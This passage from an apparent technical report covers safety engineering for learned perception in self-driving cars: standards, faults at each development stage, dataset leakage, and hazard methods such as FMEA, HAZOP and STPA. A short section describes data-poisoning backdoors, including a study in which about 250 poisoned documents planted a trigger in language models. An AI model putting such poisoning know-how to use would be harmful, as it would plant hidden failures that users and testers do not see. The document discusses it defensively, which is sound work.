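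Burton wants test inputs that are representative of the operating domain and also good at exposing failures. These aims conflict because rare, difficult scenes expose the most failures, but a test set full of them has a higher failure rate than the component would have on the road. Testers can correct for this by measuring each scenario separately and weighting the results by how often it occurs, if they know that frequency. Burton treats the measured failure rate as one of four categories of evidence. Another is tests aimed at particular weaknesses of the model.

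### When nothing is broken

Suppose the detector's developers do everything their process requires. They collect the planned number of rainy-night images, two people check every label, and a separate team tests the detector against the limit of 1 miss in 500. It misses 1 person in 600 and passes. One of the people it misses is a man carrying a mattress. The hardware works, and an investigator can find nobody who made a mistake.

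Like the detector's other misses, this is a systematic failure under IEC 61508. Engineers normally respond to such a failure by looking for a flaw and for the process step that let it through, but here they may find neither. The standard also treats the rate of systematic failures as impossible to predict accurately, yet the testers have just estimated one for a given mix of inputs.

The detector's misses are not well described as random hardware failures either. Engineers commonly guard against random hardware failures with a spare, since two devices that each fail independently 1 time in 50 will fail together 1 time in 2,500. Given the same picture, a second copy of the detector will miss the same pedestrian as the first, so the pair still misses 1 in 50.

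ISO 26262, carmakers' main functional safety standard, covers hazards from malfunctions, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functional insufficiencies. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) follows ISO 21448 in dividing these into insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. For example, the specification is insufficient if nobody considered people carrying large objects. If the team did consider pedestrians in dark coats on wet nights, but the camera and the network cannot detect them reliably, the insufficiency is one of performance.

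A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. It is often a combination, such as a dark coat, a wet road and oncoming headlights. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how the triggering condition activates the insufficiency in one element of the system, which then produces an erroneous output that contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives missed objects and "ghost" objects as examples of what ISO 21448 calls output insufficiencies.

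In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, a functional insufficiency is a dormant development fault, and the triggering condition that activates it is not an operational fault. The word "fault" suggests that somebody could have done better, but a performance insufficiency may be unavoidable with current technology.

The share of problems on real roads that comes from insufficiencies is hard to estimate. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* cites an analysis of reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles that linked most disengagements to learned perception and to decision and control systems. A disengagement occurs when a test car stops driving itself and a person takes over. It is not an accident, and some drivers take over before anything has gone wrong.

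### ISO/PAS 8800

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both car standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. The document covers three causes of undesired behaviour. The examples below are invented.

| Cause | Example in the braking car | Main basis of the guidance | Would a second copy on separate hardware help? |
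|---|---|---|---|
| Output insufficiency | The detector misses the man with the mattress | ISO 21448 | No |
| Systematic error | The program that prepares the images swaps red and blue | ISO 26262 | No |
| Random hardware error | A worn memory chip alters one of the parameters | ISO 26262 | Usually |

The specification's section on causes covers the cause-and-effect chain, the classes of root cause and the classification of errors by their effect on safety. Burton's paper, published almost three years earlier, shows how such a chain can work. Limits in the training data or the model's architecture lead to an insufficiency in the model. A triggering condition exposes the insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output. Further processing may then catch the error, for instance by checking whether the output is plausible or by suppressing answers to unfamiliar inputs. The system can take an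 unsafe action only if the error gets through, and Burton speaks of a safety-related failure only at that point.

Burton's examples of root causes include insufficient knowledge of the operating domain, differences between the training data and the data encountered in use, and oversight that cannot keep up with the amount of data. Engineers can address the causes and insufficiencies during design, or stop the remaining errors during operation.

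ISO/PAS 8800 has one clause for safety analysis and another for measures during operation. The analysis clause includes a section on using test results. The operation clause covers collecting data from cars on the road, periodically reviewing the safety argument, and retraining and reapproving the model.

Another clause gives datasets their own life cycle of requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Engineers would expect these steps for a program, and applying them to data makes sense if the data determine much of the component's behaviour, as code does in a program. An annex covers how to identify the software units inside a neural network, a question that scarcely arises for the brake controller.

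ISO leaves hazard analysis and risk analysis out of the specification because they belong to the safety engineering of the whole vehicle. This fits the definition of a hazard as a state of the system, but it leaves a detector's developers dependent on others for their targets. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that carmakers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the component. It argues that no such breakdown is available for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under some conditions and a person takes over on request. Hawkins's 95% figure also depends on a target set elsewhere, since it starts from a permitted number of missed signs.

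In February 2026, ISO recorded the specification as due for revision. It has since registered the first two parts of a full international standard, and both are still newly registered projects. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements and a life cycle for any AI technology. Later parts may cover particular methods such as machine learning. The scope of the new series includes only the term "AI errors", whereas the 2024 text lists three causes, so a safety case that relies on the three-way division should cite the 2024 edition. Work on two companion reports began in June 2026, according to the German standards body's project pages: DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

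### Aviation

Developers of aircraft software must follow a strict form of the conventional life cycle. They present their evidence to the US regulator under a process called DO-178, which relies heavily on tracing requirements to code and tests. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept the V-shaped life cycle for the conventional parts of a system and proposed a W-shaped one for the learned parts. The W adds steps for managing the data, training the model and verifying the trained model, before engineers implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again. ISO/PAS 8800 covers much of the same work in its dataset life cycle and its clause on verification and validation.

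Aviation guidance also gives developers failure limits to start from, such as the limit of 2 in 10,000 in Pai's No Entry sign example. Supporting that limit by testing would take about 15,000 trials without a failure. For the worst category of hazard, the customary limit is one failure in a billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years, to support by testing alone. Testing can't show that conventional aircraft software meets such a limit either. Regulators accept that software largely because its developers followed a demanding process, which includes tracing code to requirements. That step has no direct equivalent inside a trained network.

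### Is the difference only one of degree?

Conventional software has incomplete specifications too. The brake controller's rule covers every distance and speed but does not mention ice. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its requirements, and HSE traced 44% of the incidents it examined to specification. *Risk Management Core* (2023) says that specification insufficiencies can arise because people do not know what behaviour the environment will require, which can happen with any technology. It adds that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for dealing with specification insufficiencies.

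Written requirements can also be ambiguous. One of Hawkins's requirements is that, where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that the component must report no stop sign in more than 99% of those frames, but a hurried reader could take it to allow false detections in up to 99% of them.

Kroll and Berzins accept much of this view. They argue that every system embodies a model of the world, and that hand-written rules can hide the choices behind them. Grammars for processing language, for example, have failed on unfamiliar dialects. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* found that its statistical methods largely apply whether or not a component is learned, although learned components need extra care over problems such as over-fitting, where a model performs better on its training data than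 on new data. Khlaaf argues that techniques designed for random hardware failures are poorly suited to software, and that machine learning shares this problem and adds others.

The comparison sometimes favours learned components. Kroll and Berzins conclude that systems built mainly from data are harder to verify but in some ways easier to validate. People can ask how the team collected and measured the data, and improve it. Hand-written rules make it clearer what to verify against, but their assumptions are easier to overlook, and correcting them means changing the system.

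The "degree" view is largely right about specifications, but it is less convincing about what happens once somebody notices a gap. If a brake controller ignores ice, an engineer can write a rule for ice, read the code that implements it and test around the new threshold. If a detector misses people carrying mattresses, an engineer can add pictures of them to the training data, but will have to test the retrained detector to find out whether it now detects them and still detects everybody else.

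## Faults that enter at each stage of development

The detector's failure to recognise the man with the mattress could have had several causes. Whoever wrote the requirements may not have considered people carrying large objects, the recording team may never have filmed one, or a labeller may have seen only a mattress and drawn no box. The failure looks the same on the road in each case, but the repairs differ, and a check that finds one fault may miss the others.

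*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) analyses an underwater vehicle that uses a trained vision model to find its dock. The paper calls problems in the model's development "latent hazards" because they cannot lead directly to an accident. Wrong labels, missing data or too little training, for instance, could cause low accuracy.

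### Requirements

In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues treat the request for data as the first step in developing a model, and warn that an incomplete request leads to an incomplete training set. A late request can have a similar effect, for example if the model is trained on summer images and then used in winter.

The definition of a pedestrian can leave people out. KITTI, a widely used collection of street images, has separate classes for "pedestrian" and "person (sitting)". When Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) checked its pedestrian labels in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, they counted a figure only if annotators judged it to be a real human who was walking, running or standing. That rule is sensible for checking a dataset, but if the makers of the braking car copied it into their requirements, neither a wheelchair user nor someone who had fallen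 over in the road would count as a pedestrian.

Later stages are unlikely to catch this fault. Labellers who follow their instructions draw no boxes around wheelchair users in either the training or the test images, so ignoring wheelchair users does not lower a detector's test score. Collecting more test images under the same definition would not help. The evidence has to come from outside the project, from accident records or from people who know the roads. Schmitt and colleagues recommend involving such experts when the team decides what data to request.

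### Data collection

A team can list a condition and still record too little of it. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured the effect of one such gap. They trained two planners on NAVSIMv1, a standard set of recorded drives for testing models that plan a car's path, but left out all scenes from Pittsburgh. Both planners lost about 11 points on a 100-point driving score in Pittsburgh scenes, compared with less than one point in the other three cities.

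Pittsburgh supplies a fifth of the test scenes, so the overall score would drop by only two or three points. If the recording team had skipped Pittsburgh, the test set would have lacked it too, and the score would hardly have changed. Unfamiliar streets caused only part of the 11-point drop, since a simple model with no cameras or other sensors also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

Uneven sampling is harder to notice than a missing city, because checking that every city appears in the data would not reveal it. Of the original NAVSIMv1 training scenes, 74% come from Las Vegas and 6% from Singapore, the only one of the four cities where people drive on the left.

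Images can also disappear after the car has filmed them. Schmitt and colleagues mention lost data packets, which leave gaps in the recording. If the braking car's recorder drops frames when the scene is busiest, the dataset will have too few crowded crossings, even though the drivers visited many. The team could detect the loss by comparing the number of stored frames with the number the camera should have produced. To find uneven sampling, the team needs to count the images for each condition in the requirements, including combinations such as rain at night.

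### Labelling

The best-known early measurement of label errors comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examined ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged examples whose labels disagreed with a model's predictions, and five people judged each flagged example. For the two largest sets, they judged only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The figure was about 6% for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers still use to compare vision models.

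These were minimum figures, because nobody checked the examples the program had not flagged. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) have since relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set with seven trained annotators, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, so no single label could fully describe them.

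Wrong labels in a test set can also make the worse model score higher. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks agreed with the wrong labels on mislabelled images more often than smaller networks did, and with the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had learned the labellers' consistent mistakes along with the task.

Missing labels matter more than wrong ones for a pedestrian detector. Penquitt and colleagues found 228 people with no box and another 156 with a badly placed one in 1,497 KITTI images that had 896 labelled pedestrians. The share of missing or misplaced labels ranged from 18% to 49%, depending on how small or ambiguous a figure could be and still count as a pedestrian. Automatic tools found many of these errors but missed up to 66% of them. The tools start from the predictions of other detectors, so they cannot find an unlabelled person those detectors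 also miss.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), the same group then relabelled four datasets, including all of KITTI's training images, and scored six detectors against both the old and new labels. They used average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false reports. On KITTI, the detector RT-DETR fell from 78.5 with the old labels to 27.3 with the new ones, which suggests that it had learned to ignore what the labellers ignored. Part of this drop probably comes from small, distant objects in areas that KITTI's makers had deliberately marked "don't care", so it does not show that most of the original labels were wrong. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and went from fourth place to first. The group calls model rankings "largely stable"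 across its datasets, but KITTI looks like an exception.

Developers who reuse labelled data can inherit its faults. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) traced errors in a popular test of whether AI models report objects that are not in a picture to labels from an older dataset, COCO. Correcting the labels noticeably changed the ranking of models. The most direct way to find such faults is to have different people relabel a sample without seeing the original labels. The sample should include images on which no model disagrees.

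### The training objective

The objective determines how much each mistake adds to the total error that training reduces. If it gives a mistake the wrong weight, training will produce the wrong detector even if the training itself runs correctly.

Suppose a dim shape has a probability p of being a person. Let M be the cost of missing a person and F the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs p × M on average, and reporting a person costs (1 − p) × F. Reporting is cheaper when

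p > F / (F + M).

If the objective treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the detector should report any shape with a probability above 0.5. If the makers think a miss is nine times as bad, it should report any shape with a probability above 0.1. A detector that follows the equal-weight objective would therefore not report any shape between 0.1 and 0.5, though the makers would want those reported.

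Developers may not notice the fault, because they usually plot the training objective on their validation images and see it improve. A measure not used in training is more informative. For the braking car, the team could count how often it brakes too late in simulation. Once they know about this particular fault, they can lower the threshold without retraining.

Other effects of an objective are harder to foresee. Both planners in the Pittsburgh experiment also learn to draw a map of the road, and their objective penalises errors in the map. When Poh and colleagues removed that penalty, the disadvantage of not having trained in a place grew from 3.5 points to 5.8 for Latent TransFuser but barely changed for DiffusionDrive. Each figure comes from a single pair of training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

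### Training and choosing a model

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answers on the training data for a reason unrelated to the task, as when a model identified bears by the snow behind them. In driving data, location can be a shortcut. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of NAVSIMv1's test scenes were within four metres of a training scene, so a planner could do well on the test by remembering the street.

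To find out whether planners did so, they redivided the data so that training and test scenes came from different areas, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. They trained each model once on each division and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training. The versions trained on the original division scored 3.4 to 6.1 points higher for models that used sensors and 1.5 points higher for those that did not.

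The advantage for DiffusionDrive was 6.9 points in places where one of its training drives had passed, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The model also drew roads outside the cameras' view almost as accurately as roads within view, so it must have memorized some of the roads.

An earlier team, using scenes that a computer had partly redrawn, concluded that memorised places were unlikely to explain planners' scores, because removing Pittsburgh from the training data made no difference to the planner they tested. Poh and colleagues used recorded scenes and did not test redrawn ones, so their result applies to how most developers score planners, but perhaps not to every kind of test.

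In the same study, two versions of Latent TransFuser scored 80.7 and 80.4, each on the test set from its own division of the data. When both were tested on the same unseen scenes, they scored 81.0 and 77.2. A buyer comparing the two test reports would have seen almost no difference, because each report used a different test. Even when two detectors score equally on a shared test, the team should compare which people each one missed, because one may miss people of all kinds while the other misses mostly children.

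Choosing the model with the best test score can, by itself, make that score misleading. Training starts from random parameters, set by a number called the seed. Suppose a team trains ten copies of the detector with different seeds, and each has a true miss rate of 1 person in 50 on rainy nights. On a test with 500 rainy-night pedestrians, each copy should miss about 10, give or take 3. If the copies fail on different people, the luckiest will typically miss about 5. The team would then report 1 miss in 100 for a detector that is no better than the other nine.

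*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much model selection can inflate results on 2,047 datasets. It used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Picking the best random seed raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, and using test scores to choose between configurations raised it by 0.040. Each inflated the result in 92% of the datasets. The simplest check is to test the chosen model once on images not used to choose it.

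### Evaluation

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes leakage as a false relationship in the data that gives a model information during training that it would not usually have in operation. Examples include picking a model by its test score and testing it on streets that appear in the training data. The crudest kind is putting the same image in both the training and test sets.

Leakage can survive publication and peer review. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, examined papers claiming that complex models could predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of the claims failed because of leakage, and the complex models did not perform substantially better once Kapoor and Narayanan had corrected it. None of the errors could have been found by reading the papers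 alone. They also surveyed other fields, and the journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* website had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an update on the survey, suggests that this is a vast underestimate.

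Researchers who check for leakage still find it. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined an archive of 128 time-series datasets and found that the test set was not independent of the training set in 41. In one, 67 of the 180 test examples were identical to training examples. Another 65 datasets lacked the information needed to check whether the two sets shared sources. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that the highest published accuracies on two pathology AI benchmarks coincided with an overlap of more than 90% between training and test cases. The developers of one model had acknowledged the overlap and built a filtered test, but several later papers used the unfiltered one without mentioning the problem.

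Data leakage has also occurred in driving datasets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reported that the makers of two major datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, had split them by time but not by place. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) deliberately added leaked images to a clean driving dataset in steps, and the detector's scores rose by more than 12% in each of the first two. The study also found leakage in KITTI.

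Leakage does not always raise the score, however. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) found that the public brain scans researchers use to test tumour classifiers had a duplication rate about ten times the 3.3% that others had found in an older image test. Removing the duplicates did not change the score. A developer cannot assume that a leak explains a high score, or that a score that stays high without the duplicates will also be high in another hospital.

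The average score on a test without leakage can still hide a fault. The version of DiffusionDrive trained on the new division of the data scored six points below the original version. Most of the drop came from scenes that it failed completely, whose share nearly doubled from 5.4% to 10.6%. On the remaining scenes, its average was only 1.4 points lower.

Reporting each condition separately helps if each has enough examples. Suppose the braking car's test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of them on rainy nights. Even if the detector found all 200, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that it misses no more than about 1 in 67 pedestrians on rainy nights. Suppose also that 20 of the 200 wear dark coats and the detector misses 1 in 10 such people. The chance that it misses none of the 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the report could show zero misses for dark coats even if it listed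 them separately.

### Conversion and integration

Developers usually train a detector on large computers and then adapt it to the smaller one in the car. They may compress it by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so for parameters between −1 and 1 the steps are about 0.008 wide, and a parameter of 0.003 is rounded to 0. Many such small changes may barely change the average score but make the detector miss a few faint figures that it previously detected with confidence just above the threshold.

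The software around a detector can contain faults even when the detector works correctly. A car can estimate how far away a person is from the height of the box the detector draws around them, since someone twice as far away looks half as tall. Suppose the software halves the height and width of each camera image before passing it to the detector, and the integration team forgets to scale the boxes back up. The car then estimates that every pedestrian is twice as far away as they are. At 10 metres per second, it should start braking when a pedestrian is 15 metres away, but it doesn't start until the distance is 7.5 metres, which it would cover in three-quarters of a second at that speed.

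Schmitt and colleagues list poor synchronisation between sensors among the common problems of collecting data, and the same fault can occur in the finished car. If the radar reading is 0.2 seconds older than the camera image, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has moved two metres between them. The software may then assign the wrong distance to a person, or treat the two readings as different objects.

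All of these faults can exist despite excellent test results, because the developers may have tested the detector before anyone compressed it or connected it to the car. Testers can expose the compression error by running the same recorded images through the developers' version and the car's version and comparing the boxes one by one. This would miss the forgotten scaling if the comparison stopped at the detector's output, so testers also have to compare the estimated distances with measured ones and check when the car brakes.

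### Poisoned training data

Most of these faults are accidents, but an attacker who poisons the training data introduces one on purpose. Qi and colleagues list this as a threat at the data collection stage and suggest checking where the data came from. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach a model to behave normally unless the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so the model passes its tests.

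*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The main attack made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The result may not carry over to image detectors, but it is a good reason not to rely on a large dataset to dilute poisoned examples.

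### Describing a development fault

An engineer who finds one of these faults needs to record when it entered, which inputs it affects, whether the existing tests could have detected it, and what it would take to remove it. These details can differ greatly between faults in the same detector.

| Fault in the braking car | Stage of entry | Inputs affected | Could the existing tests detect it? | What removing it takes |
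|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition of a pedestrian leaves out wheelchair users | Requirements | People sitting or lying down | No, because the test labels use the same definition | A new definition, new images and labels, retraining |
| Few images of rainy nights | Data collection | Dark, wet scenes | Only with separate results and enough examples | More recording, retraining |
| No boxes around distant people | Labelling | Small or partly hidden figures | No, if the test labels have the same gaps | Relabelling, retraining |
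| The detector relies on familiar streets | Training | Places the recording cars never visited | No, if the test images come from the same streets | Test images from elsewhere, more varied data, retraining |
| The software does not scale the boxes back up | Integration | Every pedestrian | Not by testing the detector alone | A corrected line of code, new braking tests |

The last fault affects the most people and takes the least work to remove. Relabelling is slow by comparison. In the most careful procedure that Penquitt and colleagues tried in 2025, each box took about 104 seconds of annotators' time to draw and 125 seconds to check. At that rate, drawing and checking 10,000 boxes would take about 640 hours. A faster procedure, in which annotators answered only the question "Is the object a pedestrian?", took 38 seconds per check but introduced more errors than it removed. Retraining also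 means repeating the tests.

A failure rate leaves most of this out. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians the detector encounters. A version that misses every wheelchair user and no one else has the same miss rate as a version that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 at random. If a woman in a wheelchair crosses in front of 20 of these cars a week, the first version will miss her all 20 times, every week until somebody changes the detector, while the second will miss her about once a year on average.

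## Methods for analysing the development process

Hazard analysis methods help a team think of problems in advance, such as a dataset with too few images of rainy nights. Counting the images by condition would reveal that shortage, but only if someone thought to do it. Three established methods are FMEA, HAZOP and STPA, which engineers have used on weapons, chemical plants and aircraft. In the 2020s, researchers adapted all three to cover the development of a trained component as well as its use.

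### FMEA for a production process

A process FMEA lists the ways that making a part can go wrong, whereas an ordinary FMEA lists the ways the part itself can fail. In a car factory, a process FMEA might have a row for a worker who leaves a wheel bolt loose. In 2025, Schmitt and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, published a version for machine learning called the ML FMEA. An ISO technical report had already suggested a process-level FMEA for AI, but they found that it gave little guidance on how to do one.

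The ML FMEA divides development into eleven steps. The team collects requests for data, collects the data, imports it, validates it and preprocesses it. It then trains, tunes and analyses the model, deploys it, validates it, and analyses feedback from its use. Model validation comes after deployment in this list, but the paper also tells teams to set performance thresholds that a model must meet before deployment.

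People from different disciplines go through the steps together. For each one, a template suggests failure modes, possible causes and good practices that might prevent them. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" prompt the team to think of more. The team then gives each row three scores from 1 to 10:

- Severity is how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise.
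- Detection is how likely the fault is to get past the existing checks, with 10 for a fault that nobody would catch.

The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first. Here is an invented row for the pedestrian detector.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Collect data |
| Guide word | Too little |
| Failure mode | The team records too few rainy nights |
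| Cause | The recording drives end in March |
| Effect on the car | The detector misses a pedestrian and the car does not brake |
| Current control | Someone looks through a sample of each month's images |
| Severity | 9 |
| Occurrence | 2 |
| Detection | 5 |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 2 × 5 = 90 |
| Recommended action | Count the images for each condition before training starts |
| Owner | Head of data collection |

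Suppose another row lists a fault in which labellers sometimes draw boxes around people on posters. The brake controller ignores the brief false detections this causes, so the only effect is a flickering warning light on the dashboard. The team gives this fault a severity of 3, an occurrence of 6 and a detection score of 5. The product, 3 × 6 × 5, is also 90, so this fault gets the same priority as one that could kill someone.

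The scores are rankings, but multiplying them treats them as amounts. A severity of 9 is worse than 8, but nobody has established that it is three times as bad as 3. A one-point change in a severity score can therefore determine which row ranks higher, without changing anyone's opinion about which effect is worse. If the team had rated the death 10, the first row would score 100 and rank higher. If it had kept the death at 9 and rated the flickering light 4, the second row would score 120 and rank higher.

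Multiplying the scores also distorts the value of improvements. Lowering the occurrence score by one point reduces the first row's product from 90 to 45, but the second row's only from 90 to 75. It is safer to deal with the most severe effects first and use the other two scores to choose between rows of similar severity. The Department of Defense's grid also avoids multiplication, because people decide which risk level to assign to each combination of severity and probability.

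Teams also need to agree on whether a high detection score means that a failure is easy or hard to detect. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) gives a score of 10 to the failures most likely to be detected, yet still treats a higher product as a higher risk. On that scale, faults that are easier to detect would appear riskier.

The template's column for failure modes of the model includes entries such as "insufficient data preprocessing", which is a failure of the people preparing the data. Pai noticed the same mixture in Microsoft's list. Some of the template's suggested remedies also do not fit their causes. For poor feature engineering (the choice of which properties of the data to give the model), the suggested remedy is to document every transformation, which would help someone find the mistake later but would not prevent it.

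The method's main strength is that it covers the whole pipeline, including steps that a team focused on test scores might skip. Schmitt and colleagues say that machine-learning experts already know most of the remedies but tend to apply them when a model performs badly, without looking for problems in advance. For the last steps, which extend into operation, they recommend monitoring the model's performance for changes, keeping a way to return to an earlier version, and not letting the model keep learning in service, because nobody would have tested what it learned. After a failure on the road, engineers could also go back through the table to look for a step that the team had mishandled.

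### HAZOP on three levels

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis, comes from the chemical industry. A team of experts divides a plant into nodes, each with a function, and lists the attributes that matter at each node, such as flow or temperature. The team then combines each attribute with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of" to identify deviations from what the designers intended, such as "no flow" through a cooling pipe. For each deviation, the team looks for its causes, the hazards it could lead to, and ways to prevent or limit them.

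In 2022, Qi and colleagues applied HILLS, a three-level HAZOP method, to an underwater vehicle. The system level covers the vehicle's hardware, software and users. The life-cycle level covers the development of the model, with nodes such as data collection, labelling and deployment. The third level covers the inside of the model. Each layer is a node in models with up to five layers, and larger models are divided into blocks of layers.

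At the system level, for example, a loss of camera data can cause the deviation "no action" in the link from the camera. The current then carries the vehicle off course, and its path becomes erratic. One remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. At the life-cycle level, a labeller's mistake causes the deviation "wrong label", which leads to low accuracy. The remedy is to check the labels. Inside the model, an unsuitable setting in a layer that shrinks the image causes "wrong extracting", which loses part of the picture.

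Some of the guide words needed new meanings. "Less", which in a chemical plant can mean too little of an additive, became too little data. Qi and colleagues also added five words, including "incapable", for data that nobody can label. Applied to the braking car, the words bring up several faults quickly:

| Node | Guide word | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Part of | The definition of a pedestrian leaves out wheelchair users |
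| Data collection | Less | The dataset has too few rainy nights |
| Data collection | Perturbed | An attacker has altered some of the images |
| Labelling | Wrong | A labeller marks a person under an umbrella as street furniture |
| Labelling | Incapable | A figure is too dark for anyone to draw a box around it |

The requirements node has been added here because the list of nodes published for the underwater vehicle starts its life-cycle level with data collection. A team that copied the list could discuss every node without asking who counts as a pedestrian. Leakage is also easy to overlook because it involves both the training and test sets, while the team examines one node at a time. The original guide word "as well as" might prompt someone to ask whether any test images are also in the training set.

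After analysing each level, the team has to connect them. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words. For example, "no localisation" at the life-cycle level may explain "no action" at the system level. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because two experts can describe the same problem in different words. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only in the ideal case where the words are identical. They also sketch a network of probabilities connecting threats, causes and remedies, but the probabilities in their diagram are illustrative, and obtaining real ones remains an open problem.

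Qi and colleagues allow a team to stop before the third level if it has already dealt with every hazard. They assume that remedies at the higher levels are easier. A second guidance system can indeed protect the vehicle even if nobody knows which layer of the model was at fault. However, several of the remedies they list, such as keeping the classifier's reliability for critical objects above "X", are too vague to act on.

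### STPA in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen because someone or something fails to give the right command or gives the wrong one, as the Mars Polar Lander's software did. The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts decide which losses matter, where the system's boundary lies and which hazards could lead to the losses.
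2. They draw a control structure, which is a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. For each control action, they work out when it would be unsafe to omit it, to provide it, to provide it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon.
4. They look for loss scenarios, which are the circumstances that could bring about each unsafe control action, and turn these into safety requirements.

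A controller can be a person, a team or a machine. It bases its actions on a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. If that model is wrong, the controller can act unsafely even if it follows its rules perfectly.

People who develop the detector also give commands and receive feedback, so analysts can apply the same steps to them. An analyst describes an unsafe control action in five parts. These two are invented examples for the braking car:

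| Part | In use | In development |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The braking controller | The release manager |
| Type | Does not provide | Provides |
| Control action | The command to brake | Approval of the detector for night driving |
| Context | A pedestrian in a dark coat is in the car's path on a wet night | Nobody has measured the detector's miss rate on rainy nights separately |
| Hazard | The car is heading for a pedestrian, seconds from impact, and is not braking | The same |

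In the first case, the controller's process model shows an empty road because the detector reported nobody. In the second, the manager believes that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 725 in every condition because the test report gave only the overall figure. Better feedback would help in both cases. The car could compare the detector's output with its radar data, and the test report could give a separate miss rate for each condition.

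### DeepSTPA

Most analysts who have applied STPA to learned systems have looked only at how the systems operate. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers on the subject, covering cars, ships, drones and robots, among other things. According to its summary table, 29 modelled only operation, and the other two also modelled development.

The DeepSTPA method adds control loops for preparing the data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. It also divides the model into layers, as HILLS does. It was tried on an emergency braking system that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. For such a system, preparing data means designing the reward and the simulated traffic.

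One unsafe control action the analysis found in development was writing an incomplete reward function. A developer who thinks only about collisions may forget a secondary goal, such as not braking on an empty road, and the program will learn to ignore it. Another was choosing the wrong training settings. In operation, the learned component might fail to send the right signal to the brakes. The analysis traced this failure to possible causes inside the network, such as a layer that examined the image too coarsely.

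Qi and colleagues compared their DeepSTPA analysis with another team's ordinary STPA of emergency braking. They rated DeepSTPA as identifying hazards and causes "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA as doing so "partially". This difference was almost inevitable, because they had added more control actions to the diagram and so had more to analyse. The comparison does not establish whether the extra findings were important or whether developers would have missed them. Some of the resulting requirements are standard techniques, such as varying the training data and reusing past experience during training, which an experienced developer would probably have considered anyway.

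The coarse layer also fits awkwardly into STPA. Its settings are a design choice, so the unsafe control action would more naturally be the developer's decision to use them. Writing it that way would identify who could change the decision and what feedback they needed.

### PHASE

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA into a guideline called PHASE and applied it to three systems:

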